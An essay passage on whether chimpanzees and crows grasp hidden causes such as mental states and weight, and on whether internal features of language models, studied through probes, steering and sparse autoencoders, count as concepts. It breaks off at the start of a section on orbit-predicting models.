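The subordinate cannot observe the middle step of the longer chain, so it has to infer that step from a cue, such as which way the dominant was facing. But a chimpanzee that knows facing food leads to seeing it, and seeing it leads to going for it, can also work out that facing food leads to going for it. The shorter chain therefore predicts the same behaviour. Philosophers call this the logical problem because it concerns the reasoning behind the experiments, not how carefully researchers carried them out.

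Adding controls doesn't exclude a rule about appearances. In one version of the experiment, a dominant animal watched the food being hidden, and then a different dominant, which had not watched, came into the room. Subordinates might be bolder with the newcomer because they think it doesn't know where the food is. Or they might just expect that only animals that were present and facing the food when it was hidden will go for it.

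Povinelli and Vonk think a chimpanzee can form an abstract category such as "threat display" from pursed lips and bristling hair, and use it to predict a charge. They doubt only that the chimpanzee also explains the charge by what the other animal feels or wants.

Henley makes the same kind of objection to the experiment with crows and a fan, since a crow could infer directly that an object is hard to lift if it stays still when the fan blows on it, without thinking about weight.

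### One variable in place of many rules

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed looking for an intervening variable, a single internal state that connects many cues with many responses. Suppose a chimpanzee meets people who have their backs turned, their eyes closed, a screen in front of them or a bucket over their heads. In each case it can do three things: take their food, make a noise to get their attention, or stop bothering to hide. With a separate rule for each pairing, it needs 4 × 3 = 12 rules. With one state in the middle, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7 links:

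back turned, eyes closed, screen, bucket → "cannot see me" → take food, make noise, stop hiding

The two arrangements should also lead to different learning. Suppose the chimpanzee discovers that a person wearing a blindfold does not react to theft. A mind with separate rules has learned one new rule, and still has to learn that gestures are useless and hiding is unnecessary. A mind with the middle state needs only to connect the blindfold to that state, and the other two responses should follow at once.

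Scientists often prefer models with fewer adjustable parts, because a model with many parts can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict badly. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, Clatterbuck (2015) applies the same standard to the chimpanzee's own model of other chimpanzees. An animal that learns twelve rules separately has little experience of each, so a few odd encounters can mislead it. An animal that pools its experience should predict better, as long as the cues have the same consequences. Natural selection could therefore favour mindreading even if every prediction could also come from a rule.

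Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables but dispute what those variables stand for. The state in the middle of the diagram might stand for not seeing, or for the lack of a clear line between a person's eyes and the food, which is a fact about geometry. Either would reduce the number of links from twelve to seven. So if a blindfold immediately affected all three responses, that would be strong evidence against separate rules, but it would not establish that the chimpanzee was thinking about sight.

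### The goggles test

An experimenter might better separate a hidden-cause concept from a rule about appearances by changing what somebody can see without changing how the scene looks. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested a test of this kind, which Povinelli and Vonk adapted. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. When she puts the red one over her head, everything goes dark, but she can see through the blue one. Later, she sees people with these buckets over their heads for the first time, and can beg any of them for food.

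If the chimpanzee begs only from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people in blue buckets behave, because she has never seen anyone wear one. Povinelli and Vonk insist that the colour be an arbitrary cue and that the chimpanzee not have watched anyone else use the buckets. Their group's earlier experiments did not meet these conditions. In one, chimpanzees could beg from a person with a bucket over her head or from one with a bucket on her shoulder, and they showed no preference. Povinelli and Vonk say that even a clear preference would have proved little, since these chimpanzees had often seen how people behave when something covers their eyes.

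Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, let chimpanzees experience an object that was either opaque or see-through. In the test, the object always looked opaque to the chimpanzees, so they had to rely on their earlier experience to judge whether the experimenter could see through it. They used this experience when competing with the experimenter, but not in a gaze-following task. Perhaps competition gave them a better reason to care what the experimenter saw. But since they succeeded in only one of the two tasks, the result might also depend on something peculiar to the competitive task.

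Other researchers combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. In the original false-belief test, reported in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), apes watched a person search for an object that had moved without his knowledge, and the researchers recorded where the apes looked before he reached for it. In one experiment, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either location looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the object to be. In another, 17 of 22 did. If the apes had been looking at random, results at least this good would occur about 5% of the time in the first experiment and less than 1% of the time in the second.

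A rule could also explain these results, such as that people search where they were last facing an object. To test this, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, let apes explore a new barrier. Some apes found that it was opaque, and others found that they could see through it close up. The apes then watched a man behind that kind of barrier, and his actions were the same for both groups. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked as if they expected him to search in the wrong place.

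No rule about how the person behaved, or how the barrier looked from a distance, can explain the difference between the groups, but a rule based on the ape's own experience might. An ape that had been behind the opaque barrier could have learned that it couldn't keep track of things on the other side, and expected the same of the person. It would then be using its own experience to predict what somebody else would do, without necessarily representing *seeing* as the reason. This would still be a considerable achievement, and much more than a rule about appearances.

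The philosopher Robert Lurz designed a test that depends on how things look to somebody else. According to a review of his book in American Scientist, the test uses real yellow bananas, fake orange ones and a red see-through barrier that makes yellow bananas look orange. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned all this and watches a rival look at a yellow banana through the barrier. If the chimpanzee thinks about how the banana looks to the rival, it should expect the rival to take the banana for a fake. If it thinks only about where the rival is looking and what is there, it should expect the rival to want the banana.

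In a similar test for weight, experimenters could let a chimpanzee lift a heavy box and a light one that look alike except for their colour, and then see which one it expected to tip a beam. They could not test for gravity this way, because a chimpanzee has no comparable experience of it.

### Is the problem special to animals?

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the logical problem is a new version of an old sceptical puzzle about science, which the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. Physicists use gravity to connect the observation that somebody let go of an apple with the observation that it hit the ground. If the theory works, a law that connected the two observations directly would give the same predictions, so it seems that physicists could do without the concept of gravity.

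Hempel replied that being able to remove a theoretical term doesn't mean that we should. We also have to ask whether the term helps us reach our scientific goals, for instance by unifying what we know. Halina says the same about chimpanzees. Every mindreader, including every human, starts from something observable, so whenever one succeeds, somebody can describe a behaviour reader that would have done the same thing. An experiment that ruled out behaviour reading altogether would have to test a mindreader that had no grounds for its conclusions.

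Halina thinks the evidence comes from many experiments taken together. Chimpanzees treat a person as unable to see something when the person faces away from it, has closed eyes or is behind an opaque barrier. In a study by Alicia Melis and colleagues, nobody was looking at the food, and chimpanzees had to take account of whether somebody *could* see it. Halina argues that these situations share a mental state but no observable feature, so the chimpanzees are probably responding to the mental state. She accepts that her argument would fail if sceptics found an observable cue common to all the experiments. Lurz has suggested one cue, the direct line of gaze, that would cover many of them.

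Halina is right that sceptics cannot reasonably demand an experiment that no mindreader could pass. But the definition of mindreading she adopts from them requires only an internal state that varies reliably with what others can see and that the animal uses to predict their behaviour. The animal need not represent seeing as a mental state with its own content. A chimpanzee could satisfy this definition and still be unable to use the state in thoughts about anything but competitors and food. Her argument therefore defends the experiments better than it supports the claim that animals have a *concept* of seeing.

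### Morgan's canon and explanations after the fact

If a mindreading explanation and a behaviour rule both fit the results, many psychologists choose the rule because of Morgan's canon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, Conwy Lloyd Morgan thought that higher mental faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer in nature. He explicitly rejected simplicity as a reason for choosing between explanations, although people often take the canon to mean that simpler explanations are better.

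On this reading, the canon sets the odds before an experiment begins. Suppose one species in ten has some higher faculty, so the odds that a given species has it are 1 to 9. A result that is 20 times as likely with the faculty as without it changes the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. But if a behaviour rule makes the result just as likely as the faculty does, the odds stay at 1 to 9. Strong evidence can therefore outweigh the starting odds, and the canon matters most when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the explanations, which is the situation the logical problem describes.

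Appeals to simplicity can support either side. Povinelli and Vonk point out that a mindreading chimpanzee needs both categories of behaviour and ideas about mental states, whereas a behaviour reader needs only the categories. Tomasello and Call reply that mindreading explains all the experiments at once, while the alternative needs a new ad hoc rule for each one. The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers add that behaviour rules can "predict" a finding only after somebody has discovered it.

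Critics make the same complaint about associative explanations of physical tasks. Defenders of an associative theory can explain a quick solution by saying that the useful cue was very noticeable, and a slow one by saying that it was not noticeable enough. Unless they specify beforehand how noticeable each cue is, neither result can be evidence against the theory.

The charge is fair against explanations of that sort, but not against every explanation that avoids mindreading. Scrub jays hide food, and often move it later if another bird was present when they hid it, as if they think the other bird remembers the hiding place. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe a rival explanation by Elske van der Vaart and colleagues, who built a simulated jay. The presence of other birds stresses the simulated jay, which makes it hide and re-hide food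 more often. It behaved as real jays do in the laboratory. The simulation also makes precise predictions for experiments that nobody has yet done, and the explanation would be weakened if those predictions failed.

### Learning without limits

Associative explanations are harder to rule out when they draw on a more powerful form of learning, which the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features and new sequences of actions. It can also connect events across a gap in time, build one association on another, and change its behaviour when something it wanted loses its value.

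Such an animal could pass many tests of causal reasoning. In the fan experiment, a crow could succeed by building one association on another, as Henley's explanation requires. At the balance beam, a chimpanzee could treat "cup sinks by itself" and "hand pushes cup down" as different events and expect food only after the first.

In her paper on unlimited associative learning, Halina argues that standard causal tasks cannot rule it out. She would rather have researchers consider a wider range of explanations and study errors, biases and limits as well as successes than devise ever harder tasks to reject unlimited associative learning. Heyes raises a related worry in *Animal mindreading*, that researchers find it difficult to conceive of alternatives to "full-blown" mindreading.

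Errors can help distinguish mechanisms that succeed on the same problems, because those mechanisms may fail in different places. For example, people usually judge the smaller of two equally heavy boxes to be heavier. If chimpanzees made the same mistake when lifting boxes, an experimenter could put the two boxes at opposite ends of a beam and see which end the chimpanzees expected to sink. If they chose the smaller box's end, the same mistaken representation would probably be guiding both judgments. If they chose the larger box's end, they might be using one skill for lifting and another for beams. Correct answers on both tasks would be consistent with either explanation.

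In Povinelli and Henley's rope experiment, chimpanzees could pull in food with one side of a loop, but usually needed both ends of an untied rope. On the second and third trials of each kind, one chimpanzee, Brandy, took both sides of the loop but only one end of the untied rope. Her choices are hard to explain if she understood how the ropes moved the food.

Megan behaved differently. She started with both ends of the untied rope on six of her twelve trials, but never took both sides of the loop. Those choices fit an understanding of when both lengths mattered, but on two of the six trials she let go of one end and lost the food. She may have learned from experience that one length worked for loops and that two sometimes worked for loose ropes. The group's average success rate would not show any of this.

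### Would more experiments help?

Povinelli and Henley doubt that any refinement of such tasks would help. They begin by distinguishing what they call first-order reasoning, which is about things an ape can perceive, such as ropes, hands and blocks, from higher-order reasoning, which is about things it can't perceive, such as force. An ape that reasons about force must also represent the things it perceives, but it could represent them without reasoning about force. So evidence for higher-order reasoning is always evidence for first-order reasoning as well, but not the other way round.

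Povinelli and Henley also argue that nobody has a principled way to decide how familiar a task should be. It must be similar enough to what the animal already knows for the animal to make sense of the problem, but different enough that the animal can't solve it using its knowledge of appearances. Even if an ape had handled the untied rope perfectly from the first trial, they would say that its long experience with ropes could explain its success.

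One of Povinelli and Henley's reviewers suggested a task in which an ape has to get a peanut out of a tube by spitting water into it. Povinelli and Henley reply that an ape could do this without thinking about floating. It might use the water to touch the peanut, as it would use a stick, and only then find that the peanut rises. The ape has little else to try, because it can't remove the tube or fit its fingers inside.

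This is a good reply about the peanut, but the general argument has a gap. An ape that reasons about force needs perceptual representations, but it does not follow that these would be enough without the reasoning. A person doing long division has to see the digits, but seeing them does not produce the answer. Knowing how to grasp ropes is enough for the ape to grasp both ends, but it does not explain why the ape chose that action over others it could have carried out equally well.

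The argument also applies to people. An adult who took both ends of the rope on the first trial would have had even more experience with ropes than the chimpanzees. If no pattern of pulling could show that a chimpanzee reasons about force, none could show it in a person who never spoke. Povinelli and Henley regard it as obvious that humans reason this way, and could reply that we know this from what people say and the theories they build. That reply would be consistent, but it would mean that chimpanzees fail to provide the evidence partly because they cannot talk.

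Their conclusion also covers only tasks that give animals objects and measure how well or how quickly the animals master the tasks. It leaves open whether other kinds of task could do better. They reasonably ask for independent evidence of what first-order reasoning cannot do, or of what higher-order reasoning adds. Researchers could try to provide this by building a model of a purely perceptual reasoner, stating in advance which mistakes it would make, and checking whether apes make them.

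The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed comparing two tasks in which a chimpanzee tries to take food without a person noticing. The chimpanzee would choose between an opaque and a transparent tunnel in one task, and between a silent and a noisy trapdoor in the other. Success with the tunnels should make success with the trapdoors more likely if chimpanzees think about what the person notices, but not necessarily if they follow separate rules about tunnels and noises. Andrews (2016) discusses the proposal in *Snipping or Editing*, and according to Povinelli and Henley, she objected that it would not overcome the logical problem. Sober conceded that his tasks might be too similar, since both involve reaching for food near a person.

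Povinelli and Henley say that success on the two tasks would be correlated because in both, a wrong choice makes the person turn round and snatch the food away. This explains how a chimpanzee could learn each task, but not why one that had mastered tunnels should do better with trapdoors than one that had not. A more serious difficulty for Sober's comparison is that some chimpanzees may be more attentive or motivated than others, and so do better at both tasks. The comparison would need a third task, equally hard but unrelated to what anyone notices. If success with tunnels predicted success with trapdoors but not with this third task, differences in attention, motivation or general cleverness would be a poor explanation.

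Passing a single behavioural test cannot show whether an animal has a concept of a hidden cause or only a rule about appearances. A series of experiments can make one explanation much more probable than the other, especially if the experimenters separate the hidden cause from its usual signs and the animal applies what it has learned to new tasks.

### Three dimensions of causal cognition

Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray suggested in 2021 that researchers should put aside the question of whether animals understand causes. They propose describing what each species can do with causal information, using three dimensions that could in principle vary independently. The table applies these to New Caledonian crows:

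| Dimension | What it covers | New Caledonian crows |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Learning from one's own actions, from others' actions and from natural events | Learn well from their own actions and can use the effects of wind, but show no ability to imitate other crows |
| Integration | Combining information of different kinds or from different sources | Seem to combine how an object moves in the wind with what they know from handling objects |
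| Explicitness | Using the information flexibly, for different goals and by different means | Choose objects by weight to earn meat, but ignored weight when dropping stones onto a collapsible platform |

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, and a species' three scores place it in a three-dimensional space. Researchers could measure how close two species are in that space, and see whether humans are far from all the others or at the end of a fairly continuous spread. Starzak and Gray warn against assuming that humans would score 1 on every dimension.

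They admit that they have no agreed way of turning behaviour into scores. Averaging the scores can also hide differences between species. If crows score 1 for learning from their own actions, 1 for learning from natural events and 0 for learning from others, their average score for sources is 0.67. A species that learns from its own and others' actions, but never from the wind, also scores 0.67. The difference between the two matters a great deal for hidden causes, and researchers would have to keep the separate scores to see it.

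Starzak and Gray's model does not set a point where understanding begins. They leave that until researchers have placed many species in the space. Of the model's dimensions, explicitness is close to the requirement that a concept be reusable, and integration is close to the requirement that it support inferences. A high score on both would be good evidence of something like a concept. But a crow could get the same scores, and so the same position in the space, with either a single representation of weight or several separate skills.

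Starzak and Gray also doubt that a version of the logical problem has to arise for causal cognition. On a difference-making account, an animal can represent causes without representing anything unobservable, for instance when it learns that pressing a lever opens a lid. This makes the model easier to apply than a test for mindreading, but it also means that an animal could score highly on all three dimensions by dealing only with causes it can see.

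## When does an internal state of a trained AI model count as a concept?

Scores like Starzak and Gray's cannot show whether a crow has one representation of weight or several separate skills, and experimenters have few ways to examine a crow's internal states. With a trained AI model, they can record every number it computes, change some of them and run the model again on the same input, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent.

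### Features, probes and steering

A language model predicts text. Its developers break a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce a penalty:

loss = −ln P(actual next token)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. For chatbots, people also rank the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Nobody programs in an idea of bridges or heaviness. If a model forms such an idea, it is because the idea helps reduce the penalty.

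When a trained model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these activations that correlates with something in the input, such as a mention of a bridge. Many researchers think that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and that a layer's activations are roughly a weighted sum of these directions, such as one for "bridge" and one for "fog". A single neuron usually contributes to many features, so features are hard to find by examining one neuron at a time.

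A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read something, such as the language of a text, from a model's activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe subtracts the second from the first and outputs "French" if the result is positive and "English" if it is negative. Activations of (3, 1) give 2, so the probe outputs "French". In steering, researchers change the activations themselves. If they add (−2, 2), the activations become (1, 3), which give −2, and the probe outputs "English". The more important question is whether the model now also processes the text as English. Real layers have thousands of activations, but probes and steering work in much the same way.

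### Yetman's four conditions

The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

1. Information: the state carries information about the thing.
2. Exploitability: the system can use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables the system to behave robustly towards the thing, even when conditions change a little.
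4. Role: the state is one of the causes of that behaviour.

Yetman measures information by how much uncertainty the state removes. Suppose half of a translation model's inputs are French, and a state is on for 90% of the French inputs and 10% of the English ones. Before we check the state, we have one bit of uncertainty about the language. Checking it reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information.

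A probe could use this state to tell French from English quite well even if the model never did. The later layers might ignore the state and identify the language from something else, in which case researchers could switch the state from "French" to "English" without changing the translation. So a successful probe guarantees only the first condition. Yetman thinks a small, simple probe is also good evidence for the second, because the rest of the model could easily do what such a probe does. But the model may not use all the information it could use, so researchers have to intervene to test the last two conditions.

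A probe may also detect something other than what it was trained to find. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes worked well on the original statements, but some did worse than chance on negated versions. They had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on move lists from the board game Othello, meets all four conditions. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with 99.99% accuracy, and still reached 99.98% after the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, which it could not have done by looking up memorised games. Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple probe could read the state of each square ("mine",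 "yours" or "empty") from the model's activations. When they used steering to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

The board is a hidden cause for the model because it determines which moves are legal but never appears in the data. This result is much more direct than anything researchers have obtained from apes or crows. But it shows only that the model represents the board, and Yetman deliberately leaves open whether such representations are concepts.

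### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features serve some of the same functions as concepts. Somebody with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise it in a photograph, in a Japanese guidebook or in the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark". A model also needs to connect such different inputs to predict what comes after them, and a feature that responds to all of them connects them.

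In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few items, or features, in a very long list. Their longest list had about 34 million features, and on average, fewer than 300 were active on each token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic simply called such features "concepts".

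The feature's sensitivity is how reliably it responds when the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure, but they tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and the feature responded more strongly than any other feature did. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

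The feature is specific if it responds *only* to the bridge. A general "famous landmark" feature would be sensitive to the bridge but not specific to it. The researchers had another model score about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, from 0 (text unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clear match). Nearly all the strongest responses were to the bridge, but some weaker ones were to other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

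To test for a causal effect, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude had previously answered that it had none, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature evidently influenced Claude's answers and did not just register that the bridge had come up. But we can infer little from this about what the feature does at ordinary levels, because the setting was so extreme.

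Claude's answer was also false, which matters because something is a concept only if a thinker can apply it wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz consider two accounts of what makes an application wrong. The first requires only that other people can judge the application, as they do when they rank a model's answers. The second requires a state to have the *function* of representing something, so that its activation by anything else is an error. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training gives a model's states such functions by keeping the ones that help with prediction.

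This is a reasonable account of how a feature can misrepresent, but it would not satisfy Davidson. He denied that an earthworm makes an error when it eats poison. Natural selection presumably gave the worm's feeding response a function too, so on the second account the worm may be making an error.

### Doubts about features since 2024

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, soon questioned the feature's name. It pointed out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, a typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Most activations are weak, and Templeton and colleagues had named the feature after its strongest ones. They had argued that strong activations matter most because these have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. Still, a feature that usually responds to something else is an odd candidate for a concept of the bridge.

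A more basic doubt is whether the autoencoders find the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested them on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs rebuilt the data fairly well but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%.

The researchers then turned to two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the network at random values or kept it close to a random starting point. If the usual tests could tell whether an autoencoder had discovered a model's own features, the normal versions should have done much better:

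| Test | Normal autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading information from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Changing the bridge feature had a specific effect on what Claude said, so these results do not show that the feature was an illusion. But researchers can evidently find features that are easy to label and useful for steering without finding the parts the model uses. This weakens the inference from "we found a bridge feature" to "the model has a concept of the bridge". This problem does not affect the Othello-GPT findings, because Nanda and colleagues used probes and knew the exact state of the board.

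Other recent evidence that models have concepts does not rely on autoencoders. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description and asked for the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". Llama 3 70B gave the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The similarities between its internal states for different things stayed much the same when the researchers changed the examples. These similarities also matched people's judgments of similarity better than those from older methods of representing words, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.46.

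So the model does not just store a separate response to each description. But the match with people's judgments is a correlation, and Yetman's conditions also require evidence that these states cause the model's behaviour.

Beckmann and Queloz, however, describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move. So a language model may have both a shared representation and a collection of separate skills, and which of them controls its answer may vary by question.

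### Language and free recombination

Current language models use language, so they meet the requirement that every chimpanzee fails. They can also state what follows from a ball's being red, which Brandom's parrot could not do. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits these models well because it explains meaning by inferences and norms among speakers, without starting from representations of the world. They see training on people's rankings as one source of norms. It is still disputed whether a model takes on commitments, as Brandom requires, or only produces the sentences of somebody who does.

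Passing this test is weaker evidence of a concept in a language model than in a chimpanzee. If a chimpanzee began to give reasons, we would need to explain the ability. A language model is trained to predict sentences in which people give reasons, so we should expect it to produce such sentences whether or not it has the concepts that usually underlie them.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few questions are enough to test a student's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, we learn much less about them from the same questions.

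Evans's constraint is about thoughts, so a model doesn't necessarily meet it by writing sentences that recombine words freely. A model can write about an edible stone or a heavy nut, and so fill every gap in the chimpanzee's table of twelve thoughts, but it could produce some of these sentences by adapting similar ones. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers have recovered fall far short of human concepts, which have a structure that lets people combine them in new ways.

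A model can activate several features together without combining them. "The dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" would activate the same features for dog, man and chasing. To represent the difference, a model must also keep track of who did what. Beckmann and Queloz describe components called attention heads that can make such links, for instance between an adjective and the thing it describes. Xu and colleagues found that scrambling the words of a description made models worse at finding the right word, so the models were not merely adding up the words.

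Templeton and colleagues' feature for addition is better evidence of a reusable part. It responded to the name of a computer function that added two numbers, whatever the name was, and to a function that called another function to do the adding. When the researchers artificially activated the feature while Claude was working out the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude gave their sum, 3.

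Researchers could test a model for a concept of weight using a story instead of computer code. In the story, one of two closed boxes tips a beam, and the researchers look for an internal state that represents which box is heavier. They could then reverse that state and ask the model which box would be harder to lift, which would make a cushion sag more, and which would hold down a lid. If all three answers changed, the model would be using one representation for several purposes.

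### Stimulus-independence, error detection and inference

A language model computes nothing until it receives input, so in the strictest sense it never uses a representation without a prompt. But this requirement was meant for animals that perceive things all day, some of which can think about a stone while looking at a tree. A fairer test is whether a model can represent something that its current input neither mentions nor directly indicates. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic's researchers have found mechanisms in Claude models for planning the structure of a poem, which suggests that a model can represent something it has yet to write. A model's output also becomes part of its input, so one representation can lead to another without new input from outside. This seems close to what Camp wanted from stimulus-independence, though someone still has to supply the first prompt.

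The evidence on error detection is more mixed. Training reduces a model's errors much as the simple learning rule did for the pigeon, so improvement alone does not show that the model notices its errors. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to many kinds of mistake in code, such as misspelled names and division by zero, but not to misspellings in ordinary English. When researchers artificially activated this feature, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they pushed it strongly in the opposite direction and gave Claude faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. But the researchers supplied the code, so Claude was detecting somebody else's errors, as vervets do when they ignore an unreliable caller.

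Allen's conditions concern a thinker's own errors. Beckmann and Queloz mention features that seem to track how confident a model is in an answer. These could help it detect its errors, though they describe them as scattered checks rather than central control. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of correction. They showed Llama 3 a description with the wrong label and then asked about the same description. At first, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of *other* things, it increasingly gave the right word instead, though nobody had told it that the label was wrong. This resembles the chimpanzees that changed boxes when they got better evidence, but the model's weights stayed the same, so it learned nothing lasting from the mistake.

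Models also make inferences, and researchers can sometimes see how. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny model on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the sums it had seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also began to solve nearly all the sums it had not seen. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles using rules such as

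cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which takes the model once around the circle of 113 numbers and on to 13. The model had replaced many separate answers with one procedure.

In work on syllogisms in large models, researchers found a mechanism that followed an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that responded to its content could override it. A model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. A correct conclusion therefore may not have come from the mechanism that follows the logic. This does not show that models cannot infer, since people make similar mistakes.

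### Do models only have our concepts at second hand?

The most serious sceptical argument is that, although models are good at all of this, their words mean nothing to them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. A model trained on text connects "heavy" only with other words, not with aching arms and sagging shelves as a person does. In a passage that Yetman quotes, Bender and other colleagues described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". On this view, any order in its output comes from people, who had the concepts and wrote down what they thought.

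If "haphazardly stitching together" means looking up and joining memorised phrases, Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample. But a sceptic can give up that claim and keep the rest of the argument. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that models have rich internal representations that they can transfer between subjects, but not human-like understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that matching a model's states to something in the world does not show that the model represents it.

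*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) helps make this objection more precise, though that is not its aim. It defines a concept as a hidden variable behind a text, such as its topic or tense, and argues that predicting the next token leads a model to approximate such variables. But the most direct hidden variable behind the sentence "the food's weight made the cup sink" is somebody's thought about weight. A model's state might therefore stand for what people tend to write about heavy things rather than for heaviness. Fodor's theory faced the same problem with weight and the sinking cup.

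One reply is that meaning does not require direct contact with things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives a quark or a prime number, but we can learn by reading how these concepts relate to others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that such theories assume a thinker that already has non-linguistic representations, which models lack. This objection is weaker against models trained on images as well as text, though a photograph of a box still does not convey how the box feels to lift.

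Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different reply, that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it was trained on, as people do from the community they belong to. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, without any contact with them, because others in their community use these names. Sceptics can answer that a person joins the community by talking with others about a shared world, whereas a model may only have a record of their conversations. In a 2022 survey, researchers on language technology were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

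A model's lack of direct contact with the world matters less for concepts of hidden causes than for concepts of colours or tastes. Most people learned about gravity and viruses from others, and we still credit them with these concepts. A model's internal state can likewise stand for weight even if the model learned about weight secondhand. Researchers could test whether a state does so with a story in which every character insists that a feather is heavier than a stone, but the stone's side of a balance sinks. If the state followed the balance rather than the characters' claims, it would be tracking weight in the story and not just statements about weight.

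Language models can inherit concepts from human explanations, which limits what we can learn from their success about where concepts come from. If a chimpanzee thinks of weight as a hidden cause, it must have formed the idea without anyone explaining it, whereas a language model was trained on thousands of explanations. Othello-GPT is closer to the chimpanzee in this respect, because its training data contained lists of moves but no descriptions of a board.

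## Has a model that predicts well found the hidden cause?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out how to predict the positions of the planets without knowing what made them move. He found that each planet follows an ellipse, with the sun at one of its two focal points. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a hidden cause, a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

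Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law accounts for Kepler's ellipses and also applies to tides, falling fruit and the food on a balance beam.

Someone who knows the force on a planet can predict its orbit from its last two positions. Suppose the planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. Someone using Kepler's method would get the same answer without thinking about force, by fitting an ellipse to many past positions and continuing along it.

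An AI model that predicts orbits accurately might be using either method, or neither. Like Othello-GPT, a model trained only on orbital positions can't have learned the idea of force from human explanations.

### A model trained on orbits

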